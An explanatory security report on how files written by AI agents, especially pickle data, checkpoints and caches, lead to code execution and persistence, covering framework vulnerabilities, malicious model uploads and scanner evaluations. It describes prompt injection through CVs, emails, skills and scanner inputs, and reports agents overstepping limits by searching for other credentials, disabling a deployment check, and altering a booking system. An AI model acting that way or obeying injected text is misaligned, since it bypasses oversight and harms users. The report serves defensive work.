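# Files Written by AI Agents as Routes to Code Execution and Persistence

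## How a written file becomes running code

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as writing files and running commands, over many steps, rather than stopping after it answers a question as a chatbot does. An agent asked to repair a program reads the code, edits it, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again, sometimes for hours and often without a person checking each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, lists memory, web browsers and a computer interface among the tools that let agents pursue goals with much less human oversight.

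Agents write many files. Some are the work itself, such as a corrected program or a finished report. Others are by-products, such as saved results, settings, logs, notes for next time, and caches, which store results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. An artifact is any file or stored entry that an agent leaves behind, whether or not anyone asked for it. *From "Everything is a File" to "Files Are All You Need"* (Piskala, 2026) says that agents write files partly because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session exceeds that limit, the agent loses its working memory unless it has saved the conversation somewhere it can search. Agents save their plans for the same reason. They also read "skills", documents that explain how to do a particular task.

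Most files that agents write are harmless. A file becomes a security problem when another program executes its contents with permissions the agent never had, or long after the agent's session has ended. The limits placed on the agent may then not apply to the code that runs.

### Data to one program, instructions to another

Whether a file counts as data or as instructions depends on the program that opens it. A backup program copies a spreadsheet without interpreting it, while a spreadsheet program computes its formulas. Likewise, a build tool carries out a project's build file, which a text editor only displays. Inspecting the file is therefore not enough without also knowing the reading program, which later opens the file and acts on its contents, and the trigger, which is the ordinary event that makes it do so, such as someone opening a project or a nightly job running.

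Piskala recommends building agents around files because one program can use another's output as input even if neither was designed to work with the other. This is useful, but it also means that a program can easily read a file that nobody expected it to read when the agent wrote it.

Security engineers have dealt with this kind of confusion for decades, and the best-known case is SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two. In SQL injection, a website takes what a visitor types into a form and pastes it into a database command. If the visitor types a fragment of database language instead of a name, the database may run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command and the visitor's text separate, so the database engine cannot interpret the text as a command.

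Language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries, which solved the injection problem for databases. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's text as one stream and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between them. Training the model to favour the recruiter's instruction helps, as does marking the CV as data, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

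The risk is greater with an agent because its output is an action. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) gives the example of a phishing email whose text gets an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. When the agent writes a file, data can be mistaken for instructions twice, first when text in a web page or email directs the agent, and again when the file's contents direct the program that opens it.

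### The four links

For an artifact to have an effect of this kind, four things have to hold:

1. The agent can write the file.
2. Another program reads it.
3. That program acts on the contents as instructions.
4. It does so with more rights than the agent had, or at a later time.

Removing any one of them breaks the chain.

As a harmless example, suppose a research group has an agent that runs measurements during the day and saves them to a results file in a shared folder. At two each morning, a scheduled job loads the file, draws charts and posts them on the group's internal website. The job runs under a reporting account that has permission to change the website, which the agent's account does not have.

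The first two links hold by design: the agent can write the file because the group wants it to save results, and the nightly job reads the file because the charts depend on it. Whether the file can cause code to run depends on how the job loads it. If the file is a plain table of numbers, and the loader accepts nothing else, the worst the agent can do is make a chart misleading by getting the numbers wrong. The reporting account would still do only what its programmers wrote. If the group has picked a format that stores whole program objects, such as Python's pickle format, loading the file may involve calling functions named in the file. The file's contents then help to decide what the reporting account does when the job runs. The fourth link holds both because the account can change a website that the agent cannot touch and because it acts hours after the agent has finished.

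The group could break this chain at any link, but some fixes would be much more disruptive than others. Forbidding the agent to save results would defeat the point of having it, and stopping the job from reading them would end the charts. Switching to a plain table might take somebody an afternoon. The fourth link is harder to break than it looks, because running the job under the agent's own account removes the extra rights but not the delay. The group would also have to run the job during the agent's session and under the same limits. The file would then not let the agent do anything it could not have done directly.

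Computer scientists call a program in the nightly job's position a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with fewer rights gets to act on their behalf. David C's post applies the term to language models, calling them "inherently confusable", and contrasts them with the classical confused deputy, which engineers can fix. Likewise, nobody can promise that an agent will never write a bad file, but engineers can often make sure that the program reading the file treats it purely as data.

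Because of the delay in the fourth link, a person watching the agent would not see the effect. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) describe a class of attack in which untrusted content reaches an agent at one time (T₀) and takes effect later (T₁), with no action by the attacker in between. The content may wait in a file, which does nothing until another process reads it, or in a scheduled job, which runs on its own timer. The trigger at T₁ may be an innocent request from the owner, a step in the agent's own routine, or an outside event such as the machine's scheduler starting a job. The position paper defines the class and proposes a defence, but leaves measuring how often such attacks succeed to later work.

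### Code execution and persistence

People often mention code execution and persistence together, but they are different. Code execution means that whoever influenced a file's contents can choose commands that run on a machine without authorisation. Persistence means that an effect survives the end of the session, a restart or the removal of its original cause.

The terms "execution" and "persistence" come from the study of deliberate attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit, includes both in a public catalogue. *Execution* covers techniques that end with adversary-controlled code running on a local or remote system, and *Persistence* covers the ways adversaries keep their access across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. These definitions are too narrow for agents because they assume an adversary, and files written by agents can run commands or outlast a session even when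 nobody intended harm.

A file can lead to code execution without persistence, or the reverse. In the research group's case, a results file in the riskier format might cause one command to run at two in the morning before the next day's results overwrite the file. Persistence without code execution can happen through the instruction files that many coding agents read when they start up, which hold standing guidance such as how to lay out a project's code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that a malicious skill can add an entry to such a file. The agent cannot tell that entry from one its user wrote, and in most cases the effect remains after the user removes the skill. Because the entry is ordinary prose, a scanner that looks for malicious programs would find nothing, but the entry can still influence every later session. A scheduled task that an agent has set up can give both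 outcomes, since it keeps running commands.

The difference between commands that run once and effects that persist is clearest during cleanup. If the commands ran once, deleting the file afterwards achieves little, and it is more useful to find out what they did. If the effect persists, somebody has to find whatever is sustaining it, which may be different from what caused it.

### Accident, manipulation and unauthorised means

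A dangerous artifact can arise in three ways. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, classifies an agent's dangerous actions similarly and gives examples from the company's records.

The simplest way this happens is by accident. The agent misjudges how far its action reaches, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It might save experimental settings in a folder it believes is its own, when another program loads whatever it finds there.

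An outsider usually manipulates an agent through prompt injection. It can be enough for the agent to read instructions in a web page, document or email that the outsider wrote, and then write a file that follows them. The outsider needs no account on the machine and no contact with its owner.

The remaining cause is harder to classify because the agent has understood its task and is working on it, but by means nobody authorised. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. In one case from its incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching through settings for other credentials it could use. In another, a check blocked a deployment and the agent tried again with the check switched off. Anthropic writes that such behaviour is tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. Its test set of real overeager actions held 52 examples, enough to show that the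 behaviour happens but far too few to show how often. The behaviour is not limited to programming. ASD (2026) discusses an ABC News report about an assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had wanted the classes but had not explicitly approved either step. The assistant's actions did not take effect through an artifact in that case, but an agent that will change a booking system to get its user into a class might also change a settings file to get its tests to pass.

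Anthropic adds the possibility of a misaligned model, one that pursues its own goal instead of its user's, though it reported in that post that it did not see this in practice at the time. A nightly job that runs whatever a file contains will do so whether the file came from a mistake, a hostile email, an overeager agent or a misaligned model. A filter that looks for hostile text in what the agent reads can help against manipulation but not in the other cases, while a safer loader helps in all of them.

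### Why the edge of the workspace is not the whole question

The workspace is the folder a user gives an agent to work in. A sandbox limits what the agent's process may read, write, run or contact. Something outside the model, usually the operating system, enforces these limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a common arrangement in which the agent may read files, edit those in the workspace and run routine commands, but must ask before going further. Programs that the agent starts inherit the same limits, so it cannot get around them by launching another tool.

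Some apparent sandboxes only require the agent to ask for permission. According to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code in manual mode asks before its file tools reach outside the folder where it started. An approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can, unless the user has turned on sandboxing. Approval is a weak barrier in practice. Users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post.

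An agent in a properly enforced sandbox can affect things outside its workspace, even if it can write only inside it. The programs the agent starts inherit its limits, but a program that someone else starts later does not, even if it reads the same folder. The research group's nightly job is one such program. Others are a developer's editor and the version-control system that records changes to the project, which open files in the workspace all day because the project is there.

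Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) reach the same conclusion through testing. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a series from the company Pillar Security, they report that agents seldom needed to break a sandbox to get past it. They divide the boundary into what the agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those writes. Their questions about any such system closely follow the four links: what can the agent write, which components read it, and which of those execute code outside the agent's policy?

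Agent developers have partly accounted for the risk of writes inside the workspace. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists folders that stay read-only within the otherwise writable workspace, including those that hold version-control records and Codex's own settings. According to the same page, the workspace also includes the machine's temporary folders by default, so it extends beyond the project to folders that other programs commonly use.

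Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to review risky actions in the user's place, but lets edits inside the project folder through without that review. Anthropic's reasoning is that people can inspect these edits afterwards through version control. This is sensible for source code that somebody reads before it runs. It is much less reassuring when the file runs before anyone inspects it, or when version control is set to ignore the file, as is routine for caches and other generated files.

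## Saved objects that run code when loaded

While a program runs, it holds its data in memory as objects. An object might be a single number, or a table of measurements together with the functions that sort and average it. The objects disappear when the program stops. Serialization turns them into bytes that the program can save in a file or send to another machine, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from those bytes. Agents need both to recover their state after a pause and to get results back from code they run on a remote machine.

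The research group's nightly job could read a plain table safely, but if it had loaded a pickle file, the file's contents would have influenced which functions the job called.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

According to the software company Synopsys, saved data alone may not be enough to restore an object, so a pickle file also holds instructions for the loader and the values those instructions need.

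The loader follows the instructions in order. Some create simple values, such as numbers or text, and others collect values into lists or dictionaries (tables that pair names with values). An instruction can also name a function or a class (a template for a kind of object), which the loader then imports by finding the code with that name on the machine and making it available. Another instruction can make the loader call the imported function or class with values from the file.

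Suppose the nightly job loads a saved measurement that has a date and a temperature. The file contains the name of the measurement class but none of its code, because pickle stores classes and functions only by name, according to the Python documentation's *pickle* page. The loader imports the class, creates an empty measurement and fills in the date and temperature. Python's developers left the code out so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved before the fix.

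Filling in blanks doesn't work for every object. The documentation's example is an object that reads a text file line by line. Pickle cannot store an open file, so the object saves the file's name and the current line number. On loading, it reopens the file and reads forward to the same line. For harder cases, a class can specify a function for the loader to call and the arguments to pass to it. This lets pickle store a very wide range of objects, but the loader cannot check whether the function was chosen by the class's author or by somebody who tampered with the file. By default, it imports any function the file specifies, including those in Python's standard library that run operating-system commands.

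Pickle rebuilds complicated objects by calling functions, so no patch could remove this danger without also removing that feature. Python's developers therefore treat the danger as a property of the format that users have to know about, and they warn, "Only unpickle data you trust."

The calls happen during loading, before the program has an object to examine. The nightly job could check that it had received a table of numbers, but the check would come too late. Inspecting a suspicious file can also run its code, because the command in Python's pickle module that displays a file's contents carries out the file's instructions. For files from untrusted sources, the Python documentation recommends a separate tool, pickletools, which lists the instructions without executing them.

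### Restricting what a pickle can call

A programmer who has to keep using pickle can restrict which classes and functions a file can load. The loader looks up each one by name, and Python lets the programmer replace that lookup with one that refuses every name or accepts only a few harmless ones.

Listing what the loader may import is much safer than listing what it may not. A denylist has to include every dangerous function in Python and in every package on the machine, as well as harmless-looking functions that can be used to reach the dangerous ones. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that uses an allowlist for this reason. The security company's engineers reviewed published research on pickle attacks and concluded that a file cannot carry an exploit if it imports only objects that meet certain criteria, including that they can neither execute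 code nor lead to its execution. The allowlist blocked every technique they knew of. It will also block some harmless files, because the scanner cannot distinguish a legitimate import that nobody has reviewed from a malicious one.

Restricted loading can fail, as it did in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Pickle is the default format for PyTorch model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, according to *Pickle Scanning*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing models. Attackers have exploited this by uploading malicious model files to that site, as Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* documents. PyTorch's restricted mode for loading weights was supposed to accept only simple types such as lists, dictionaries and tensors (arrays of numbers), according to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework*.

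In 2025 the researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a flaw in the restriction let a model file run commands even in this mode. Zhou's report, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, points out that PyTorch's own documentation had treated the restricted mode as safe, so many of the people exposed had taken the recommended precaution. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and PyTorch's developers fixed it in 2.6.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

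The repair closed that gap, but a restricted loader is still a pickle loader with a check in front of it. If the check has another gap, the file can again do whatever an ordinary pickle can. Python's developers show how to restrict the loader, but they also suggest that anyone concerned about security consider a different format.

### Formats that hold only data

The main alternatives are safer because they can express less. JSON is a text format for simple values, and nearly every programming language can read it. Safetensors is a format Hugging Face developed for model weights.

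| Format | What it can express | What loading it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Nearly any Python object, including instances of a program's own classes | Import and call any function on the machine that the file names |
| Pickle with restricted loading | Simple types, plus any classes the programmer permits | Call only the permitted functions, provided the restriction has no gaps |
| JSON | Text, numbers, true, false, an empty value, lists and dictionaries | Produce those values, which the program may then act on |
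| Safetensors | Named arrays of numbers, with short text notes | Produce the arrays and notes |

Safetensors suits model weights, which are only arrays of numbers, but not an agent's half-finished conversation. JSON could hold the conversation, but it couldn't directly store an object of a class that the agent's developers wrote. They would have to convert the object to text and numbers before saving it and write code to rebuild it. This extra work helps explain why pickle remains popular, but it also means that the developers decide in advance what the rebuilding code can do.

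A saved file is unsafe to load if any part of it is unsafe. MLflow, a tool for storing and tracking models, can save many models without pickle. *Pickle-free models* warns that this does not extend to SHAP explainers, which are objects that estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. An explainer can contain a model, and storing that model in a safer format would leave the rest of the explainer as a pickle. MLflow advises loading explainers only from trusted sources.

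According to the Python documentation, loading untrusted JSON does not "in itself" let anyone run arbitrary code. The program that loads it may still do something dangerous with the values, such as creating an object of whatever class a value names, which recreates part of pickle on top of JSON. Two popular agent frameworks did something like this.

### smolagents and the results that came out of the sandbox

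The clearest case in an agent framework involves pickle itself and occurs in smolagents, Hugging Face's open-source library for building agents that act by writing and running Python code. Running that code directly on the user's machine is risky, so the library can send it to a remote executor, which runs it in a container or a hosted sandbox. The calling program stays outside, passes variables in and receives the results.

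The calling program and the sandbox exchanged values as pickles, so the calling program unpickled data from an environment meant to contain unchecked code. That code, or anyone who had taken over the sandbox, could craft a reply that made the calling program run functions of their choice. Those functions would run outside the sandbox, so even perfect enforcement of its limits would not have prevented this.

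All four links from the previous section are present. Code in the sandbox can write the reply, the calling program reads it, and unpickling runs its instructions with the rights of the account running the calling program. The trigger is the return of a result, which happens throughout an agent's normal work. This doesn't require a file on disk, because serialized data behaves the same way whether a program reads it from a folder or a network connection.

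Peter Girnus, Demeng Chen and Brandon Niemczyk found the flaw, CVE-2025-14931, while working for the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro that reports vulnerabilities to software makers. According to the Zero Day Initiative's advisory, *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025), the team submitted its report to a bug bounty programme on 9 December 2025, and the programme rejected it the next day as out of scope. The vendor then closed the case as a duplicate of another report. On 18 December the team published the advisory with no fix available, and could only suggest restricting interaction with the product.

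GCVE's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability catalogue, lists the flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The score measures how easy an attack would be and how much harm it could do, not whether one has happened. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 26 December 2025. An automated forecast in the same entry, dated October 2026, put the chance of exploitation at about 1%.

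Public databases differ on whether a fix exists. In June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) still listed the flaw as having no solution and every version up to 1.23.0 as affected. In July, *PYSEC-2026-543* (2026), from OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, gave the same range and no fixed version. But the security company Aikido (2026), in an entry published on 19 May 2026, lists 1.24.0 as vulnerable and 1.25.0 as fixed.

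The flaw is fixed for anyone who runs version 1.25.0 or later of the library and keeps the default setting. For version 1.25.0, Hugging Face's *Python code executors* describes remote executors that exchange only JSON by default and raise an error if they cannot represent an object safely. The documentation for version 1.26.0 gives the same default. Aikido adds that the repaired library labels each message as safe data or pickle and rejects unlabelled messages in the older format. Users can still turn pickle back on for compatibility, but Hugging Face advises this only for those who fully trust the execution environment. People who use a sandbox because they don't trust the code may be unable to meet that condition.

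The disagreement between databases could mislead people. A developer who relied on GitLab's entry might have kept using 1.24.0, believing it was unaffected, or might have seen no point in upgrading at all.

Hugging Face also corrected its description of the local executor, which runs an agent's code on the user's own machine with some restrictions. In the documentation for 1.25.0, it called the local executor suitable for untrusted code. In the documentation for 1.26.0, it says that the local executor is not a security sandbox and that users should run untrusted code remotely. This is better advice, but if more people follow it, more programs will depend on remote results coming back safely.

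### LangChain and the application's own output

CVE-2025-68664, a vulnerability in LangChain that does not involve pickle, became public in December 2025. LangChain is a popular framework for building applications around language models. It saves objects as dictionaries and marks them with a reserved label so that the loader can distinguish them from ordinary data. When ordinary data contains the label, the saving functions are supposed to escape it, or alter it so that the loader will recognise it as data. They failed to do this, so anyone who could get the label into ordinary data could make the loader treat that data as a genuine LangChain object.

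The effects were narrower than with pickle. According to LangChain's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the loader already refused classes from outside LangChain's own packages. But some classes inside those packages make network calls or work with files as soon as a program creates an instance. An attacker could also make the loader fetch secrets, such as the API keys an application uses to access a model, from the settings of the running process. The advisory's title describes the flaw as secret extraction, and LangChain rated it critical.

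The case matters for agents because the bad data could come from a model's own reply, which an application might save and load again a moment later without any outsider touching the stored copy. LangChain's maintainers warned that "trusting your own serialization output makes you vulnerable" if untrusted data is in it. They wrote that the most common route was through extra fields that accompany a model's reply and that prompt injection can influence. The text of a web page could thus affect the reply and, through it, what the application built when it loaded its own records. The features at risk included message histories, some caches and some ways of streaming output to the user.

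LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of its core package. The saving functions now escape the label. The loader now accepts only classes on an allowlist, no longer fetches secrets unless a developer enables this, and by default rejects a type of text template that can run code. Escaping alone would have fixed the reported bug, but the other changes limit the harm if somebody finds another way to get false objects into the data.

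### LangGraph's checkpoints and caches

LangGraph, from the same company, is a framework for agents that keep track of their progress. It saves checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state that let it resume after a pause or a crash. Researchers found several ways a stored checkpoint or a cached result could lead to code execution, and resuming an agent is a routine operation that can trigger it.

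A vulnerability in LangGraph's default serializer became public in November 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) explains that the serializer had a JSON mode that, unlike ordinary JSON, rebuilt custom objects, and that loading data saved in this mode could run arbitrary Python code. Version 3.0 of the checkpoint package fixed the vulnerability.

Another flaw was in LangGraph's cache, which first tried to store results in msgpack, a compact format similar to JSON, and used pickle for anything msgpack could not handle. *CVE-2026-27794 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), identifies this fallback as the default before version 4.0.0 of the checkpoint package. Only applications that had turned on caching were exposed. An attacker also needed write access to the cache, for example because several systems shared it or because it was a writable file, according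 to Positive Technologies' *Redis · Redis · CVE-2026-27794*.

The most disputed flaw is CVE-2026-28277, which LangGraph's maintainers disclosed in March 2026. Checkpoints in msgpack could also contain instructions to rebuild Python objects, so an altered checkpoint might run code when an agent resumed. The maintainers rated the flaw as moderate and argued in their advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), that anyone able to alter a checkpoint must already have broken into its storage. They knew of no attacks that had used the flaw and no practical way to exploit it in existing deployments.

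Three months later, *From SQLi to RCE*, by the security company Check Point, reported that attackers could run code by combining the loading flaw with a SQL injection flaw in the component that stores checkpoints in a SQLite database. The attack threatened only teams that hosted LangGraph themselves and let users control a filter on searches of an agent's history. LangChain's managed service uses a different database and was not vulnerable. LangChain has patched both flaws and a similar injection flaw in another storage component.

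The maintainers were right that an attacker needed some way to influence the stored data, but the attacker could do that without breaking in. An agent may also have write access from the start, because SQLite keeps a whole database in one file, and that file may be in a folder the agent can edit. The advisory treats such access as a serious incident, but in that setup it would be normal.

Even with the March update installed, LangGraph still rebuilds unfamiliar objects by default. Version 1.0.10 added an allowlist, but the loader only logs a warning when it accepts a type that is not on the list. Developers have to turn on a strict mode to block those types. LangGraph can then work out most of the allowlist from the data types that the application declares. However, some storage components do not support the allowlist, and a developer's own loading function can bypass it.

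### When an honest file becomes a risk

Not every pickle is dangerous. In *Pickle's nine flaws*, Batchelder says the security problem comes from pickles that someone has crafted by hand to do harm.

When a program uses pickle to save an ordinary table of measurements, the file contains only the instructions needed to rebuild that table. If a cell contains a hostile sentence copied from a web page, the sentence loads as text, not code. An agent that saves its results this way by habit has done no harm, but the next program must load the file with pickle, which is riskier than the job requires.

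The file is risky to load if somebody else can change it after it is saved. In the research group's shared folder, any colleague or other agent with write permission could do this. The Python documentation suggests signing the data, which means storing a signature computed from the file and a secret key. The nightly job would recompute the signature before loading the file and reject the file if the two didn't match.

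A valid signature shows that a file came unaltered from the key's holder, but not that it is safe. If an agent's process holds the key and prompt injection leads the agent to write a harmful pickle, the signature will still be valid. Signing would not have helped with the LangChain flaw either, because the application itself wrote the data and nobody altered it afterwards.

The effect of loading a file can also change while its contents stay the same. Pickle stores classes by name, so loading an old file uses whatever version of the class is then on the machine. If an agent edits the measurement class on Tuesday, the job that opens Monday's results that night will run the edited code. Programmers usually want this, and Python's developers gave it as the reason for the design. But Monday's file would still match its signature, so the group would also have to review the change to the class.

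## Malicious model files and the tools that look for them

Most public evidence about harmful pickle files comes from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload or download models. The site hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026). None of the reports below describes a file that an agent wrote, but they are still relevant because a program loads a downloaded pickle the same way as one from a local folder, and because researchers have used the site to measure how well scanners work.

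### The incidents so far

In early 2024 the software company JFrog was scanning every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published that February, reported about 100 models with harmful payloads. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that 95% of these were built with PyTorch.

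One of these models gave a remote server control of any machine that loaded it. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, so JFrog suspected that researchers were responsible. To investigate, JFrog connected a decoy machine containing fake secrets to the uploader's server. No commands arrived, and the connection dropped after a day.

It is unclear how many of the 100 were attacks. JFrog wrote that it had counted only "real, harmful payloads", but also that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face came from researchers or bug-bounty hunters trying to show that they could run code. Users reported one related model as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. Otherwise the site marked such files as unsafe but still let people download them. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models,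 or fewer than one in 2,500.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe, and called the technique "nullifAI". Both models contained code that would have given a remote attacker control of the machine, but ReversingLabs thought they looked "more like a proof-of-concept" than a campaign. Neither imitated a popular model, and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed its scanner.

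The PyTorch files that Rapid7 found look more like a real attack. When a program loaded them, they downloaded and started software for controlling the machine remotely. The software came from a toolkit made for security testing, which criminals and suspected state-backed groups have since adopted. Two of the files were 495 bytes, far too small to hold a useful model. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files. Rapid7 mentions no victims in its report, which it last updated in July 2026.

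The case with the largest apparent audience did not involve pickle. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository (a project's folder on the site) that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it became the site's top trending repository, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the download count was almost certainly inflated, because most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that looked machine-generated.

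The malware was in a script beside the model, and the instructions included running it. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. It used a scheduled task to start that program with the highest rights on the machine, then deleted the task seconds later. This step therefore gave code execution without persistence. HiddenLayer found six more repositories under another account, with a nearly identical script. Hugging Face took down the fake repository.

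### How scanners work and why they miss files

A pickle scanner usually reads a file's instructions without executing them. It lists the functions and classes that the file would import and checks them against a denylist, an allowlist or both. ModelScan, an open-source scanner, uses a denylist. According to *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), Trail of Bits' Fickling uses an allowlist, and PickleScan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face relies on, uses both. A few scanners instead load the file and monitor what it does, which is sensible only on a disposable machine.

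Denylists miss dangerous functions that nobody thought to list. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ModelScan on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for research, and it missed nine. Five of the nine used functions that were not on its list. Another three brought in further code only during loading, so ModelScan, which never loads the file, had little to find. ModelTracer, which does load the files, missed 40. It raised an alarm for only a few kinds of system activity, which did not include reading or overwriting the user's files.

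A scanner with a perfect list of dangerous functions can still fail if it reads a file differently from the program that later loads it. The scanner may classify the file as harmless, or stop because the file is damaged, while the loader runs the instructions in it. Something like this happened with the nullifAI models. PickleScan checked that a file was well formed before looking for dangerous functions, and stopped with an error if it was not. Python's loader makes no such check, so it may run harmful code before it reaches the damaged part.

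Python's own tools can interpret the same pickle file differently. The format has no official specification, only three programs that come with Python and read it. Two of them load pickles, and PickleScan and ModelScan depend on the third, pickletools. Applegate and Kellas generated random valid pickles and compared how all three programs handled each one. They found 14 kinds of discrepancy, four of which could let a malicious file past a scanner. They reported all 14 to the Python Software Foundation, and Python's developers had released six fixes by the time the paper appeared in May 2026.

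JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three flaws in PickleScan, two of which arose because PickleScan and PyTorch handled files differently. In one, PickleScan used a file's name to decide how to read it, whereas PyTorch used its contents, so a misleading name could make the scan fail. In another, an error in an archive stopped PickleScan but not PyTorch, which ignored the error and loaded the model. The third flaw was that PickleScan matched module names against its denylist too literally, so it rated some dangerous imports as merely suspicious.

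JFrog rated each flaw 9.3 out of 10 and reported all three on 29 June 2025. PickleScan's maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September, three months before JFrog published its account. By 17 September, CISA knew of a proof of concept for the archive flaw but had recorded no attacks (GCVE, 2025).

Much of the danger in these cases came from treating a failed scan as a pass. JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. That rule would have caught the damaged files and the faulty archives even if no one had foreseen either trick, but it would also reject harmless files that the scanner cannot read.

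Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows the most severe label that any of them gives. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that this catches some malicious files that a single scanner would have missed, but that it also lets one scanner's false alarm set the label the site shows. The paper describes two malicious test files uploaded in Skops, a format that none of the scanners supported. Hugging Face labelled both "Safe", when "unscanned" would have been accurate.

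### How common pickle is, and how often the warnings are right

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

This is much lower than an earlier figure from Kellas and colleagues, who found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Kellas and colleagues counted repositories of every age and identified pickle by file extension alone, while Qin and colleagues looked only at new repositories and checked the doubtful files. Still, the gap probably means that people publishing new models have been moving away from pickle. But old models stay in use. In March 2025, people were downloading repositories that contained pickle 2.1 billion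 times a month, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle.

The newer study found 9,544 pickle files. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no scan results for the other 685. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found that all were harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, and used a general-purpose Python function that attackers also use. The 685 files without scan results were harmless too.

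So all of the site's most serious warnings about popular new models were wrong. The study did not manually inspect files with a "safe" label, so it cannot show how many of them were malicious. It would also have excluded most of the uploads described above, because a malicious model from an unknown account seldom gets 1,000 downloads a month.

To measure how often scanners flag harmless files and miss malicious ones, Qin and colleagues assembled 959 harmless and 92 malicious files and ran three existing scanners and their own new scanner, DITTO, on them. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner finished scanning.

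| Scanner | Files finished | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Fickling flagged nearly everything because its default allowlist permits only a few of Python's built-in types, and almost every model uses something from a machine-learning library. PickleScan caught every malicious file it finished scanning, but by these figures about three-quarters of its alarms were false. On the site, the proportion of false alarms would be higher, because far fewer than 9% of real models are malicious. People who see that many false warnings are likely to ignore them.

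ModelScan looks like the best compromise among the older tools only if the files it did not finish are ignored. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with 170 artificial files, grouped into families of near-copies. ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached one for only 67 of the 135 families whose true status the researchers had recorded, and it left 48 malicious families undecided. Fickling and another scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all 48, but ModelAudit also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless families, and Fickling flagged all 50 of those it judged. Adding scanners to ModelAudit caught nothing new and removed none of its false alarms.

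DITTO does better because it checks what a file does with a function as well as which function it imports. It finds the pickle data using the machine-learning library's own loading code, which avoids most of the mismatches described above. It then simulates loading the file without running any risky steps, and gives a record of those steps to a language model, which judges whether they look like a normal part of rebuilding a model. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the other tools.

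DITTO's developers also built the test, so the comparison may favour it. The results also depend on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, most of them harmless demonstrations of an attack, but it made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A scanner that contains a language model can also become a target of prompt injection. In a preliminary test, Qin and colleagues hid an instruction to ignore warnings inside a file, and DITTO still recognised the attack. They accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

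### Blocking instead of warning

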